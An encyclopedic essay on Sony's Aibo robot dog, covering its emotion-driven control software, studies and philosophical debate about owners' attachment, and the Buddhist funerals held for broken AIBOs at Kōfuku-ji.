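# Sony's Aibo robot dog: attachment, mourning and moral status

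## What Aibo is and how it works

Aibo is a line of robot dogs that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006 and again from 2018. The robots are about the size of a puppy. They walk on four legs, chase a pink ball, and react to touch and to a limited set of spoken words. Sony built them as companions, and they do no useful work. The company wrote the name as AIBO for the earlier models and as aibo for the 2018 model. Sony's *Operation Manual* (1999) for the first model derives the name from "artificial intelligence", from "eye" joined to "robot", and from the Japanese word *aibō*, meaning a partner or pal.

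Toshitada Doi, a Sony engineer, began work on robots in 1994 with Masahiro Fujita, an artificial intelligence specialist at the company's Computer Science Laboratory. Machine vision and speech recognition then made too many mistakes for a robot to do a serious job in someone's home. Fujita thought people would tolerate the same mistakes, and might even find them interesting, in a robot meant only to entertain, as long as its behaviour stayed complex or surprising enough to watch. *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発* (藤田 [Fujita], 景山 and colleagues, 2003) explains that safety and reliability were obstacles to useful home robots, and that switching to entertainment avoided both.

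Sony's *ヘルプガイド(Web取扱説明書)* (2018), the Japanese manual for the 2018 model, describes an aibo as acting on its own feelings and desires, and warns that it may not always do what its owner says. This description makes it easy for an owner to see a harmless lapse, such as walking past a ball, as stubbornness.

### Launch, models and prices

Sony announced the first model, the ERS-110, on 11 May 1999 and began selling it on 1 June, only over the internet. It cost 250,000 yen, and buyers in Japan took all 3,000 units in about 20 minutes. The 2,000 units for the United States, priced at $2,500 each, sold out within four days, according to *SONY's AIBO (1999)*. An improved version, the ERS-111, followed in November, and Sony received 135,000 orders for the 10,000 units available.

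Some later models cost less. The ERS-210, which looked somewhat like a lion cub, started at about $1,500 and was the best-selling model, with over 65,000 units sold. The round-headed ERS-311 cost 98,000 yen. Sony had sold more than 150,000 AIBOs by 2006, when it ended the line to save money. It had once received almost as many orders for the ERS-111 alone. Sony revived the line with the ERS-1000, which went on sale in Japan on 11 January 2018.

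| | ERS-110 (1999) | ERS-7 (2003) | ERS-1000 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera, stereo microphones, infrared distance sensor; touch on head and paws | Sharper camera, stereo microphones, two infrared distance sensors; touch on head, chin, back and paws | Nose camera, second camera for mapping, four microphones; distance, presence and light sensors; touch on head, chin, back and paws |
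| Moving joints | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Processor | 64-bit, 50 MHz | 64-bit, 576 MHz | Qualcomm Snapdragon 820 |
| Connectivity | None | Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi and 4G mobile |
| Price | 250,000 yen ($2,500) | $1,500 to $2,000 | About $3,000 |

Aibo's joints changed little in two decades. Sony's *Help Guide* (2018), the English manual for the ERS-1000, lists 22 joints, and the four legs have always had twelve in total. The larger change, in the connectivity row, is that the 2018 model depends on a remote service for some of its functions.

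### From a touch to an action

The early robots had crude senses, and the engineers designed around those limits. A custom chip picked out patches of colour in the camera image, which was enough for an AIBO to find, follow and kick a coloured ball. The ERS-110 took commands as musical tones because it could pick those out even with a television on. Users asked for speech, so Sony added speech recognition to the ERS-210. The robot replied without words, copying only the loudness and pitch of the owner's voice. 藤田 and colleagues explain this choice as a way to keep people from expecting too much of its hearing.

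Aibo's response to its sensor readings depends on stored values that represent drives and emotions. In *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues list five drives, which they call "instincts" (sleep, curiosity, affection, battery charging and exercise), and six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust). Roughly, a drive makes a type of activity more likely, such as looking for company or for the charging station, while an emotion responds to events. Sony's *AIBO's emotions*, a page of the ERS-210 manual, gives examples of these events, with "discontent" in place of disgust. Approval, a favourite colour or play with the ball triggers joy, a scolding or a disliked colour triggers anger, and a steep drop in front of the robot triggers fear.

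Two of Sony's patents describe the mechanism, though the product may differ from them in some details. In *Robot, method of robot control, and program recording medium* (Nagatsuka and Inoue, 2006), the software identifies the type of input, changes the level of each emotion by a parameter specific to that type, and then selects one of the emotions. *Robot apparatus* (Inoue and Yokoyama, 2002) links emotion to behaviour. An input changes the robot's emotion and drive models, which then determine its next action.

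A high drive is not enough to set off an action if nothing in the surroundings fits it. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Moving Up the Food Chain*, describes a version of the software that he developed with Sony from studies of real dogs. It places the six emotions in a space with three dimensions: pleasantness, arousal and confidence. Pleasantness is high while variables such as hunger and thirst stay within set limits. Arousal depends on the time of day and on unexpected events, and confidence on how certain the robot's recognition of an object is. The software then scores each possible behaviour *i* on two counts:

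V*ᵢ* = f(M*ᵢ*, R*ᵢ*)

Here M is the motivation from the internal variables, R is the strength of the matching external stimulus, and V is the resulting value of the behaviour. Each behaviour inhibits the others until only one remains, which stops the robot from switching back and forth between two behaviours of nearly equal value.

The researchers tested a small part of this on an AIBO in a walled pen 120 centimetres square, with a red disc for food, a blue one for water and a green one for the robot's master. When hunger was high but the food stimulus was weak, the robot explored instead of going through the motions of eating. The trial also revealed a fault when hunger was high and only water was in view. The top level of the software chose the "ingestive" group of behaviours, which covers both eating and drinking, but no action in that group scored well on both motivation and stimulus,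 because the robot could see no food and had little thirst. Their remedy was to arrange the groups differently. This was laboratory software with three of its twelve planned groups in place, so it is better evidence of how Sony's engineers thought than of what ran on the robots people had at home.

When an AIBO holds out a paw and its owner pats it on the head, the head sensor registers the touch and the software classes it as praise. The emotion module then applies the changes stored for praise, for example raising joy from 40 to 55 and lowering anger from 20 to 10. (The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps is from the patents.) The new levels and whatever is in the camera's view affect the choice of the next action, so the robot might now wag its tail instead of sulking. Its lights also change. According to Sony, the face on the last version of the ERS-7 showed green for happy,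 blue for sad and red for angry.

The pat also affects what the robot will do later. AIBO's actions form a network in which each state leads to several others with certain probabilities, so the same pat does not always get the same response. The robot adjusts these probabilities through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program repeats more often what has earned it a reward. Because the pat came just after AIBO offered its paw, the chance that it will do so the next time the owner sits in front of it rises, perhaps from one in five to one in four. A scolding would have lowered that chance.

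Owners can praise Aibo with words as well as touch. Sony's *Words understood by the AIBO® Entertainment Robot*, from the ERS-7 manual, states that "Good AIBO" has the same effect as praise by touch. For the 2018 aibo, a gentle stroke on the head, chin or back is praise, and a slap on the back is a scolding. The manual also lists phrases that count as praise, such as the Japanese for "thank you" and "well done", and phrases that count as scolding, such as "silly" and "you're bad at that".

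The "emotions" are control variables, numbers that rise or fall with sensor readings and that the program uses to pick an action. Arkin also describes the internal state of these robots as a set of variables, and concedes that it is relatively simple. The engineers were open about the purpose. Fujita and colleagues wrote that the software gives users the impression of a robot *as if* it had instincts and emotions, and so encourages them to empathise with it. Sony's advertising left out the "as if". A European brochure of October 2004 called the ERS-7 "capable of being happy, sad, afraid, surprised and angry" and promised that it would become the buyer's best friend. Whether anyone could wrong such a machine is a moral question that the software's design alone does not settle.

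### Growing up and having a personality

Sony sold AIBO robots as pets that grow up. An AIBO's body never changes, but its network of behaviours does. Fujita and colleagues describe growth as an update, over time, of the modules that hold the links between states, so that an older robot can take actions that a younger one can't.

Much of AIBO's growth followed a schedule that Sony had written in advance, and owners of the ERS-7 could skip it. According to Sony, the robot started as an adult unless the owner chose to begin with a newborn puppy. The puppy could not walk at first, and Sony advised owners in the manual to encourage it by showing it the ball and the toy bone. Sony explained that an impatient owner could switch straight to the mature personality. The robot would then carry its bone, kick the ball in various ways and walk some distance on its own, and it would keep whatever it had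 already learned.

An ERS-1000 matures from infancy to the prime of life in about three years, faster or slower depending on how people treat it. As it matures, new behaviours appear and the strength of its drives changes. Personality is a summary of these drives. Sony's manual for the ERS-7 defines it as what becomes noticeable when the five instincts converge, and ERS-1000 owners can look up their robot's current personality in a phone app. One aibo may be a clingy type that seeks people out and pesters them, another a "wild" type that pays little attention to anyone. An aibo's personality can change if the owner behaves differently or even introduces a new toy.

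Aibo's movements are mostly scripted. Animators at Sony built the sits, stretches and recoveries from a fall by hand, in a program called a motion editor. For walking, a program generated the gait, which had too many interacting parameters for a person to tune. The engineers instead used a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants, keeps the better ones and varies them again. They ran this search themselves, and the robots shipped with the results.

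A robot in the home learns on a smaller scale, by adjusting how often it does things and storing names, faces, places and preferences. Owners can also teach the ERS-1000 a new movement directly. The owner tells it to learn, presses a paw pad so that the leg goes limp, and guides the leg through a motion of up to 15 seconds, which the robot then replays. It can store 30 of these movements. Owners can publish them for other people's robots to download, and if the original owner withdraws one, it disappears from every aibo that had it.

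### Faces, maps and the cloud

The ERS-1000 adds face learning and home mapping to the older loop. It can learn up to 100 faces without the owner registering them, and it learns sooner the people it meets more often. With experience, it begins to act pleased when it sees some people and angry or uneasy when it sees others. A second camera, low on the back, tracks fixed features of the rooms to build a map of the home. Only the nose camera takes photographs, several a day if the owner allows it. The robot uses the map to avoid obstacles and to run a patrol mode, in which it visits points the owner has marked, looks for a particular person and reports to the app.

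Aibo's eyes are two small OLED screens, the type of display that many phones use. Most of its expression comes from its eyes, tail and ears. The eyes dim and brighten with the light in the room. When someone watches the camera feed remotely, the white dot in each eye turns into a star surrounded by lines like a camera's aperture, so that people in the room can tell.

Sony's manual states that an aibo can grow only if its owner joins the paid "aibo Basic Plan" and links the robot to Sony's servers. The servers collect what the robot has learned from seeing and hearing, store its photographs, regularly back up the data in its body and send it new software. A more expensive "Premium Plan" adds extras, such as an alert when the robot has not found someone on its patrols for some time.

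The software that ran the earlier ERS-7's behaviour came on a removable Memory Stick. The record that makes one aibo different from another of the same model is now stored partly in the robot and partly by the company. An owner can erase this record by resetting the robot from the app, which returns it to its original state and permanently deletes its memories of its owner and everything it has learned. Even correcting the sex chosen at setup requires a reset. Sony also tells owners to reset an aibo before they pass it on to someone else. They must wait until the subscription has run out, because the plan does not transfer with the robot.

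## Attachment to Aibo: what studies found, and whether it rests on deception

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular individual. Someone who is attached seeks the individual's company, takes care of it and feels its loss. Aibo is mass-produced, and an owner who would happily swap theirs for an identical one likes Aibos but isn't attached to their own.

In *Designing Man's New Best Friend* (2022), de Visser, Topoglu and colleagues had 29 students at the US Air Force Academy give commands to an ERS-1000 for ten minutes. The robot responded correctly only 55% of the time, but the students still rated it as warmer, more intelligent and more trustworthy afterwards than they had at the start. Novelty can look like attachment at first, and ten minutes is too short to tell whether this good first impression would have led to attachment.

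People also tend to like things more as they encounter them more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. An owner who rates a robot more highly after six months may have bonded with it or may just be used to it. Believing that the robot is alive is different from being attached to it, since a child can think a toy is alive and still forget about it within a week, and an adult can grieve for a boat without thinking it was alive.

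### What owners wrote to each other

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 posts that owners had written in online AIBO forums without being questioned by researchers. The posts came from 182 adult owners, according to Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*. The most common subject was AIBO as a piece of technology (75%), followed by its mental states (60%), social rapport with it (59%) and its lifelike qualities (49%). Owners seldom gave AIBO moral standing, for example by writing that it deserved respect, had rights or was to blame for something it did.

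Since 75% and 59% add up to 134%, at least 34% must have treated AIBO both as technology and as company. The real overlap is probably larger.

In *What is a human?*, Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) quote one of the rare moral posts, by an owner who was too often away at work to play with the robot and felt that "he deserves more than that". Others were furious when someone on a live television programme threw an AIBO into the garbage, and one compared it to burying puppies in a bag. Kahn and colleagues warn that such reactions are hard to interpret. Someone who objects to hitting a robot with a baseball bat may be thinking of what the robot cost or of trouble with its owner, or may simply dislike violence. To separate these motives, they were adapting a method in which children judge aliens who do harm on an Earth where no people live.

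The forums are good evidence that some owners felt a bond with their AIBO, but they don't reliably show how many did, because anyone who lost interest after a month had little reason to keep posting. The researchers also had doubts about their findings. *Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, which draws on the forum study, acknowledges that people respond to robots quickly and powerfully in social terms, but describes the relationship as "psychologically impoverished", especially from a moral perspective.

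### A month with a dog and a month with a robot

*Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared Aibo directly with dogs. The participants were 19 women aged 18 to 29, all students at Auburn University in Alabama. Each was to spend one month with a dog and another with an ERS-1000, in random order. She met each partner twelve times to pet it, play with it and practise commands. The dogs were Labradors from the university's scent-detection programme. The students chose their robot's name, sex, eye colour and collar before they met it.

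The researchers measured oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding in humans and other mammals, in urine samples taken before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions. Over the month, the change in oxytocin during a session rose with the dogs and fell with the robots. These trends differed significantly (p = .002), but the dog and robot results did not differ significantly at any single session. The difference was closest to significance at the last session (p = .064), where the comparison included only eight women. The researchers calculated effect sizes only for significant pairwise tests, so there is none for oxytocin.

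To measure attachment, Klumpe and colleagues adapted the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale, a questionnaire of 23 statements rated from 0 to 3. The students scored about one standard deviation higher for the dogs (d = 1.02, p = .002), a large effect by the usual convention. However, a statistical model that also included the order of the partners and each woman's openness to experience found no significant effect of partner. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the small sample, which is plausible but leaves the true size of the gap very uncertain. The students' opinions were clearer. When asked whether a nice companion robot could be as good as a companion dog, they answered "no" in 79% of the 38 responses.

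The set-up favoured the dogs in several ways. All but one of the women had owned a dog before. The activities suited a dog and left out things that only the robot can do, such as taking photographs. The sessions took place in laboratory stalls, and no student took her robot home. Because the students shared five robots, the researchers reset each one to its blank state before it met a new student. With only a month each, the students never saw a robot past its infant stage. The result covers the first month with a borrowed robot and does not show how an owner feels after five years.

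Klumpe and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Imamura and colleagues, in which people who had lived with a companion robot for more than two months had higher oxytocin levels than people without one. Those owners may have bonded with their robots or merely grown used to them. People who choose to live with a companion robot may also already differ from people who don't.

### Children, patients and the trouble with comparing them

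Children treat an AIBO much as they treat a living dog, though they tell the two apart. Melson, Kahn and colleagues, in *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (2009), studied 72 children aged 7 to 15 with an AIBO and with a living Australian Shepherd. Over 80% spoke to the robot and gave it commands as often as they did the dog, according to *What do children make of robot dogs* (2009), a summary of the study. Nearly half stroked it gently at least once despite its hard surface. The children were no more likely to say it was all right to hit the robot than the dog, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Older children tended to see the robot as less real. The researchers wondered whether the children were forming a new category, "neither artifact nor living being".

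A child can be gentle with a robot in one session and never think of it again, so none of this is yet attachment. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot…* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which children aged 3 to 6 started contact with an AIBO more often than with a live dog. However, 30.5% refused contact with the robot, compared with 18.2% with the dog.

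Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) tested whether Aibo could relieve loneliness in nursing homes. They compared residents visited by an Aibo, residents visited by a living dog, and residents who had no visits. Loneliness fell in both groups that had visits. Residents became attached to both the robot and the dog, but how attached they were did not predict how lonely they felt, so the bond may not have been what helped. De Visser and colleagues also list relieving loneliness among Aibo's uses.

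A robot dog does not help with everything a living dog does. Van Der Steen and colleagues studied 65 children with autism or Down syndrome. Some had five therapy sessions with a living dog, some had five with WowWee's CHiP, a simpler robot dog than Aibo, and the rest had no treatment. The children who worked with a living dog improved more in emotional attunement and in regulating their emotions than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly on four other measures, including social confidence. The study is described as randomized, but the researchers recruited the robot group separately and later, which weakens the evidence on the robot.

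Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what people were comparing Aibo with. It does fairly well when the alternative is nothing, but worse when the alternative is a dog. For a nursing-home resident, the alternative to a visit from Aibo may be an afternoon alone. The robot arrives with a person and gives everyone something to talk about, which could ease loneliness even if the resident felt nothing for it. The Alabama students were comparing Aibo with a living Labrador, and most of them had owned a dog.

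Unlike the residents and students, owners selected themselves. They wanted a robot dog enough to pay for one, usually well over a thousand dollars, and then lived with it while it learned their faces or habits, so they are the people most likely to become attached to an Aibo. The methods also differed, with researchers using spontaneous writing from the owners, questionnaires from the residents, and hormone measurements and questionnaires from the students. Nobody has yet followed the same people from purchase through several years of ownership with all of these measures.

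### Sparrow's argument

The idea of giving robot pets to lonely old people is the main target of *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow has no objection to AIBO as a toy, and suspects that most of the 90,000 or so people who had bought one by then thought they were getting a cool gadget. He objects to the robot as a companion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

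1. The most important benefits of a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own.
2. A robot dog has no experiences. For the foreseeable future it will only imitate emotions.
3. To get those benefits from a robot, a person must therefore mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a creature that can love them back.
4. We have a duty to ourselves to see the world accurately.
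5. An owner who loves a robot pet as a pet fails in this duty, and a company that builds robots to encourage such love does wrong.

Sparrow begins by accepting that stroking an animal can relax people and that walking a dog helps them meet others. But a dog can also share an experience with its owner, which a thing without experiences cannot do. The dog needs food and attention and suffers without them, so looking after it can be kind and neglecting it can be cruel. Sparrow thinks people cannot be kind to a robot, any more than to a rock, because there is no one there to receive the kindness.

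Sparrow then uses a thought experiment to argue that this matters even if the owner is happy. He imagines elderly people in a drab nursing home, where a virtual-reality machine convinces them that they are going to balls and skiing downhill while they lie in bed and see almost no one. They are delighted. Most people would still think this a bad way to treat them, and Sparrow thinks it would be bad even if they knew about the simulation and chose to stay in it. On this view, pleasure that rests on an illusion adds nothing to a life. Readers who think happiness is good wherever it comes from will disagree, and Sparrow replies that they should then have no objection to handing out "happy pills".

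Sparrow considers the duty to see the world accurately a weak one. He grants that some self-deception helps people, as when overestimating their ability improves their performance. The duty applies when a delusion leads someone to put time and energy into a worthless relationship. Even then, he finds it a little dramatic to call the owner unethical, and prefers foolish or misguided. He makes a more serious charge against manufacturers who intend the delusion or can foresee it, and quotes promotional copy that calls AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

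### Do owners have to be mistaken?

The claim that owners must mistake the robot for something that loves them looks wrong in its simple form, and it is the claim on which the evidence bears most directly. At least a third of the forum sample spoke of AIBO as technology and also of rapport with it, so knowing that it was a machine evidently did not stop them from enjoying its company. *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes an owner, Ms Boutchia, who had planned to sell an AIBO named Lila but felt guilty when a buyer turned up with $850, and kept the robot. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings", she said, but she had come to see a personality in Lila and felt protective. She also felt guilty about playing with her two newer models. This is one person, but it is close to a textbook case of attachment, because she owned other AIBOs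 and Lila was the one she wouldn't part with.

People can also play along with a story. De Visser and colleagues introduced their robot to some students as a named puppy in training and to others simply as a robot. The students who heard the puppy story praised the robot more and used its name more often. Presumably none of them took it for a real puppy.

Sparrow could point to the Alabama study in reply. Some of the students gave the robot's lack of genuine feeling as a reason to prefer dogs, and one complained that a human is mainly controlling the robot, "which is not genuine". If seeing the robot accurately tends to weaken the bond, a strong bond may depend on misperceiving it. But the students also had less time with their robots than any owner, which is another possible explanation for the weak bond.

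A different reply is that owners perceive something real. *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) takes up the term "sociomorphing", which the philosopher Johanna Seibt and colleagues coined for perceiving the actual social abilities of something that isn't human and adjusting to them. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, means attributing human traits to it. Someone who undresses in front of a dog without embarrassment is sociomorphing, because they know that the dog is company of a kind and that it won't judge them.

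Zebrowski and McGraw argue that Aibo's owners treat the robot as neither a dog nor a child. Their example is a Japanese owner who compared getting an Aibo to having a new baby and added that it wasn't just a robot, "because we had to raise it". In their view, such owners first drew on their experience with dogs and babies, then learned what an Aibo could do and treated it accordingly. This is consistent with the finding that children seemed to put AIBO in a category of its own. The evidence about owners is thin, though, because it comes from a single 2015 New York Times video about a handful of Japanese families.

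How well the sociomorphing reply works depends on what the owner believes. "It knows my face" is true of an ERS-1000 in a modest sense, because the robot tells people apart and treats them differently. "It does that more since I praised it" may well be true too. "It missed me" is false if missing someone involves feeling anything. Sociomorphing can explain the first two beliefs without treating the owner as deluded, but not the third. Zebrowski and McGraw concede that nearly all the meaning in today's interactions with robots comes from the human side, and that "I love you" means something very different from an Aibo than from a person.

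Sparrow anticipated the owner who says "I know it's a robot, and I love it anyway". He answers that people who really love a robot as they would a pet, and not as they might love a car, must hold the mistaken belief unconsciously. This saves his argument, but if no statement by an owner can count as evidence against the hidden belief, the forum posts can neither support nor refute the claim. Sparrow would need some independent sign of the belief, such as owners being surprised when the robot fails to do what only a feeling creature would do, and he doesn't offer one.

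Sparrow has a better answer, which doesn't depend on owners holding a hidden belief. He argues that love and friendship have proper objects, and that our sense that these feelings are worth having depends on what they are directed at. Romantic love for an animal does not improve a person's life, even if the love is sincere and the person fully understands that its object is an animal. If a robot is the wrong sort of object for love, then Ms Boutchia's understanding of what Lila is doesn't make her affection worth any more. The dispute is then about what deserves owners' affection rather than what they believe, and surveys and hormone tests can't settle much of it. *Social Robots and Society* describes a continuing split among ethicists, some of whom see anthropomorphism towards robots as a mistake that can lead to deception, while others find it useful or fitting.

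The charge of deception is strongest when the owner doesn't understand what the robot is. A buyer who reads that the robot has real emotions and believes it has been misled in the ordinary sense. So has a confused nursing-home resident who thinks the robot is a live dog, if the staff don't correct the mistake. The charge is weak when an owner knows how the robot works and is still fond of it, which leaves only Sparrow's view that the fondness is misplaced.

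Sparrow extends this view to grief. He suspects that "grief" for a robot pet is often only sentimentality, of a "morally deplorable" sort. He makes an exception for a robot that has been around while the children grew up. Its owners might reasonably grieve when it "dies", as they might over a cheap watch with a history, but he insists they would be mourning the memories attached to it, not the robot itself.

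## The end of repairs and the funerals for broken robots

In 2002, when Sparrow dismissed most grief for robot pets as sentimentality, Sony was still making and repairing AIBOs. On 26 January 2006 the company announced that it would stop production by March. It was restructuring and wanted a smaller robot development unit, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006). Doi, the engineer who had started the project, held a mock funeral for AIBO with colleagues.

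Sony ended the Aibo line in 2006, but owners could send broken robots to its "AIBO Clinic" for about eight more years. Sources disagree about when the repairs ended, but March 2014 has the best support. Two articles by AFP reporter Miwa Suzuki, *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (2015) and *Fido funeral* (2018), give that month. *Robot Reincarnation* (Robertson, 2018) gives it as the month when Sony stopped producing spare parts. *From AIBO to robosphere* (Fleres and Damiano, 2025) puts the end of support in 2013 and the formal end of repairs in 2014, which fits if Sony withdrew in stages, as the paper describes. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) states that Sony stopped servicing the robots when it ended the line in 2006, which is far too early.

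Hideko Mori, 70, had lived with her AIBO for about eight years and told Suzuki that she "never thought there was a limit to his life". The robot stopped moving in May 2014, two months after the clinic closed. She emailed an engineer who had worked at Sony, asking on the robot's behalf if it had no choice but to die because it couldn't walk. The engineer put her in touch with the repair company A-Fun, which had the robot working again two months later.

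### Repairs from donor robots

Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded A-Fun in 2011. According to Satō's *Remembering AIBO*, he thought a manufacturer should stay responsible for what it had sold, and set up the company to repair any Sony device that was out of warranty. This account is more plausible than Fleres and Damiano's, which describes A-Fun as a response to the end of AIBO repairs. The founding date they give makes that unlikely. A-Fun began working on AIBOs when an owner asked for help. Nobody at the company had repaired one before, they had no parts or design plans, and the job took four months. Word spread, and by about the summer of 2016 the technicians had repaired 400.

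Sony no longer made parts, so the technicians had to take them from other AIBOs. At first they bought old units in online auctions. When owners heard that the company needed parts, some began to donate their broken robots. By February 2015 dozens of AIBOs were in for repair and more than 180 were on the waiting list. A repair could take months because parts were so scarce.

Owners and staff spoke of the robots in medical terms. Owners typically reported "aching joints", and the company called the donated units organ donors. Staff said "surgery" instead of "repair", according to a 2018 paper on the rites by Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe, which White and Katsuno cite. Hiroshi Funabashi, who supervised the repairs, told Suzuki that he tried to restore old AIBOs to health and did not add new functions.

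Fleres and Damiano argue that the owners, the robots and A-Fun formed a self-organising system, a network whose members keep it going without outside direction. The robots needed owners to charge them and A-Fun's technicians to repair them. The owners needed the technicians because they preferred repairing their own robots to replacing them, and the technicians needed the owners as customers and as a source of donor robots. In their view, the network would fail if any of the three were removed.

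A-Fun's repairs kept AIBOs working long after Sony gave them up, but could not do so indefinitely. A-Fun relied on donations for parts that nobody was making any more, and every repair used some of them up.

The technicians hesitated to take donated robots apart because their owners had treasured them for years. Norimatsu told Satō that the staff first wished to "express respect to the robots and offer prayers for the repose of their souls". The company made it a rule to remove parts from a donated robot only after its funeral.

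### The services at Kōfuku-ji

The funerals took place at Kōfuku-ji, a 450-year-old Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. Its head priest, Bungen Oi, had been a radio enthusiast in his youth. There are two accounts of how he became involved, and both may be true. Satō writes that an A-Fun engineer who lived nearby suggested the funerals to him, while White and Katsuno write that Norimatsu had heard Oi on a local radio programme and thought him interesting.

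Oi held the first service in January 2015, for 17 robots according to Satō and National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, or 19 according to Suzuki. Oi decorated the altar with flowers and fruit, as he would for a person. At later services he added pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers, which he thought might suit the robots better. At the fourth service, in July 2016, A-Fun's engineers surprised him with AIBOs they had programmed to chant the sutras (Buddhist scriptures) in his place.

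The best-documented service is the sixth, on 26 April 2018. Suzuki counted 114 robots, while White and Katsuno, one of whom was there, counted 109. The robots stood in rows on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, each with a tag showing where it came from and which family it had belonged to. Incense burned while Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, the main scripture of his Nichiren school of Buddhism. He then walked along the row waving prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their bodies, read a prayer passing on the merit of the service to those spirits, and spoke informally to the guests. A small humanoid robot called Palro and two robot dogs recited the closing sutra. Then A-Fun's employees packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them off for dismantling.

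About fifty people attended, and the company's staff outnumbered the owners. National Geographic describes the ceremonies as closed to the public, with employees standing in for the robots' families. Many owners took part only by post, sending their robots with letters that gave the robot's name and told how it had spent its life. One owner wrote that they were relieved there would be a prayer for the robot. Another wrote, "Please help other AIBOs", and described crying over the decision to say goodbye.

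Some later writers have confused the number of robots with the number of ceremonies. Fleres and Damiano refer to approximately 700 mortuary rites between 2015 and 2018, or about one every two days, and Shih (2026), in *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, repeats this as 700 memorial services. There had been six ceremonies by the end of April 2018, and Suzuki reported that A-Fun had sent off some 800 robots in them. The sixth, held that month, was for 114 robots, which leaves about 686 for the first five, so the 700 may be a count of robots from shortly before the sixth service.

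Even the figure of 800 is approximate. If the first service was for 17 robots and the sixth for 114, the four in between must have averaged about 167 each to reach that total. White and Katsuno write that the temple held a service whenever around a hundred robots had accumulated, although Norimatsu spoke in 2016 of waiting for 150.

It is unclear whether the services continued after 2018. White and Katsuno, writing in 2021, describe them in the present tense but mention none after the sixth. Fleres and Damiano, writing in late 2025, also mention none after 2018. A-Fun may have held more with less publicity, since reporters probably found the sixth less novel than the first.

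### Rites for needles, dolls and computers

The Japanese name for such a service is *kuyō*, a memorial rite that people hold for the dead and for objects they have used. The best-known rite for objects honours worn-out sewing needles. It goes back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603, and draws on folk customs and Buddhism. People also hold rites for dolls, including "bride dolls", which families may offer after losing a young or unborn child, and child-like dolls that new parents receive to protect a baby from harm. Robertson lists services for tea whisks, clocks, spectacles, calligraphy brushes and brassieres. A newspaper cartoon once made fun of the practice by showing a memorial for lost golf balls.

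Banshō-ji, a temple in an electronics district of Nagoya, held a service for computers in May 2002, before Kōfuku-ji held any rite for electronics. In a half-hour ceremony, the head priest, who also ran a software company, read out the owners' names and chanted a sutra in front of a row of desktops, laptops and printers. The city had recently begun requiring residents to notify city hall and get a permit before throwing away a computer. For 1,000 yen, the temple held the service, obtained the permit and arranged the recycling.

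Robertson points out that a temple can burn needles or dolls at the end of a rite, but that burning a robot would release toxic fumes and waste valuable metals. Robots and computers therefore need a different last step. At Banshō-ji they were recycled, and at Kōfuku-ji the robots were dismantled for spare parts, which kept other AIBOs working longer.

### What the rite meant to those involved

News reports usually presented the funerals as a sign that people believed AIBOs had souls, and Oi's statements gave them good reason to. He said in 2015 that the service was an occasion for the robots' souls to pass from their bodies, and he told Suzuki in 2018 that "all things have a bit of soul". But he also told Satō that AIBO is a machine without feelings that "acts as a mirror for human emotions".

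Oi's statements are easier to reconcile given the Buddhist teaching he cites, that everything, including mountains, rivers, grasses and trees, has Buddha-nature, the potential to attain Buddhahood. If a robot dog has a soul only in this sense, then so does a needle, and holding a service for the dog implies nothing about whether it could feel pain or miss its owner. But Oi told White and Katsuno that the teaching means everything has consciousness, which they regard as conflating two different notions. The prayer he wrote for the services is more cautious. They translate its last line as a hope that the feeling will reach AIBO "and the spirit seemingly within the machine", and explain that the Japanese wording leaves open whether there is a spirit.

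Norimatsu also told Suzuki that he felt the robots had souls, and that the rite's aim was to "return the souls to the owners and make the robot a machine". A soul that goes back to the owner sounds a lot like the owner's own affection. On this understanding, a technician can use parts from a family's AIBO after the rite without disrespect.

On a second, similar reading, the rite helps people part with something they value. Satō explains that such ceremonies let an owner dispose of an object without lingering attachment. Robertson describes them as a service for things that are no longer useful but that people can't simply throw away. This reading explains why the service came just before dismantling and why the owner's letter expressed relief. It also requires little belief from the owner, since someone could think of an AIBO as entirely a machine and still not want to picture it being taken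 apart without some kind of farewell.

The rite was also useful to A-Fun and the temple. Owners may be more willing to send in a robot if they know there will be a prayer, and A-Fun had no other source of genuine parts. Robertson, who regards religious organisations as partly a service industry, expected the publicity to bring Kōfuku-ji money it needed. The temple receives donations, but both Oi and Norimatsu firmly denied to White and Katsuno that money was the motive, and Oi told off other researchers for misunderstanding *kuyō* in this way. A service can be sincere and also bring in donations, as ordinary funerals do.

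White and Katsuno emphasise a third element, play. Oi had been "thrilled over the interesting mismatch" between new technology and an old ceremony, and the pliers on the altar and the chanting robots look like jokes that everyone there understood. His prayer covers the history of cybernetics, Nobel's dynamite and Marie Curie's radium. When the anthropologists asked why he held the services, he cited the historian Johan Huizinga on the importance of play and sang a line of "Lucy in the Sky with Diamonds". They conclude that people at the services enjoyed treating AIBO as both artificial and alive, and felt no need to settle which it was. AIBO's software had four stages of life, from infancy to adulthood. Sony's engineers had considered programming a death but decided it would be a bad idea in an entertainment robot. According to White and Katsuno, the owners added death as a fifth stage themselves.

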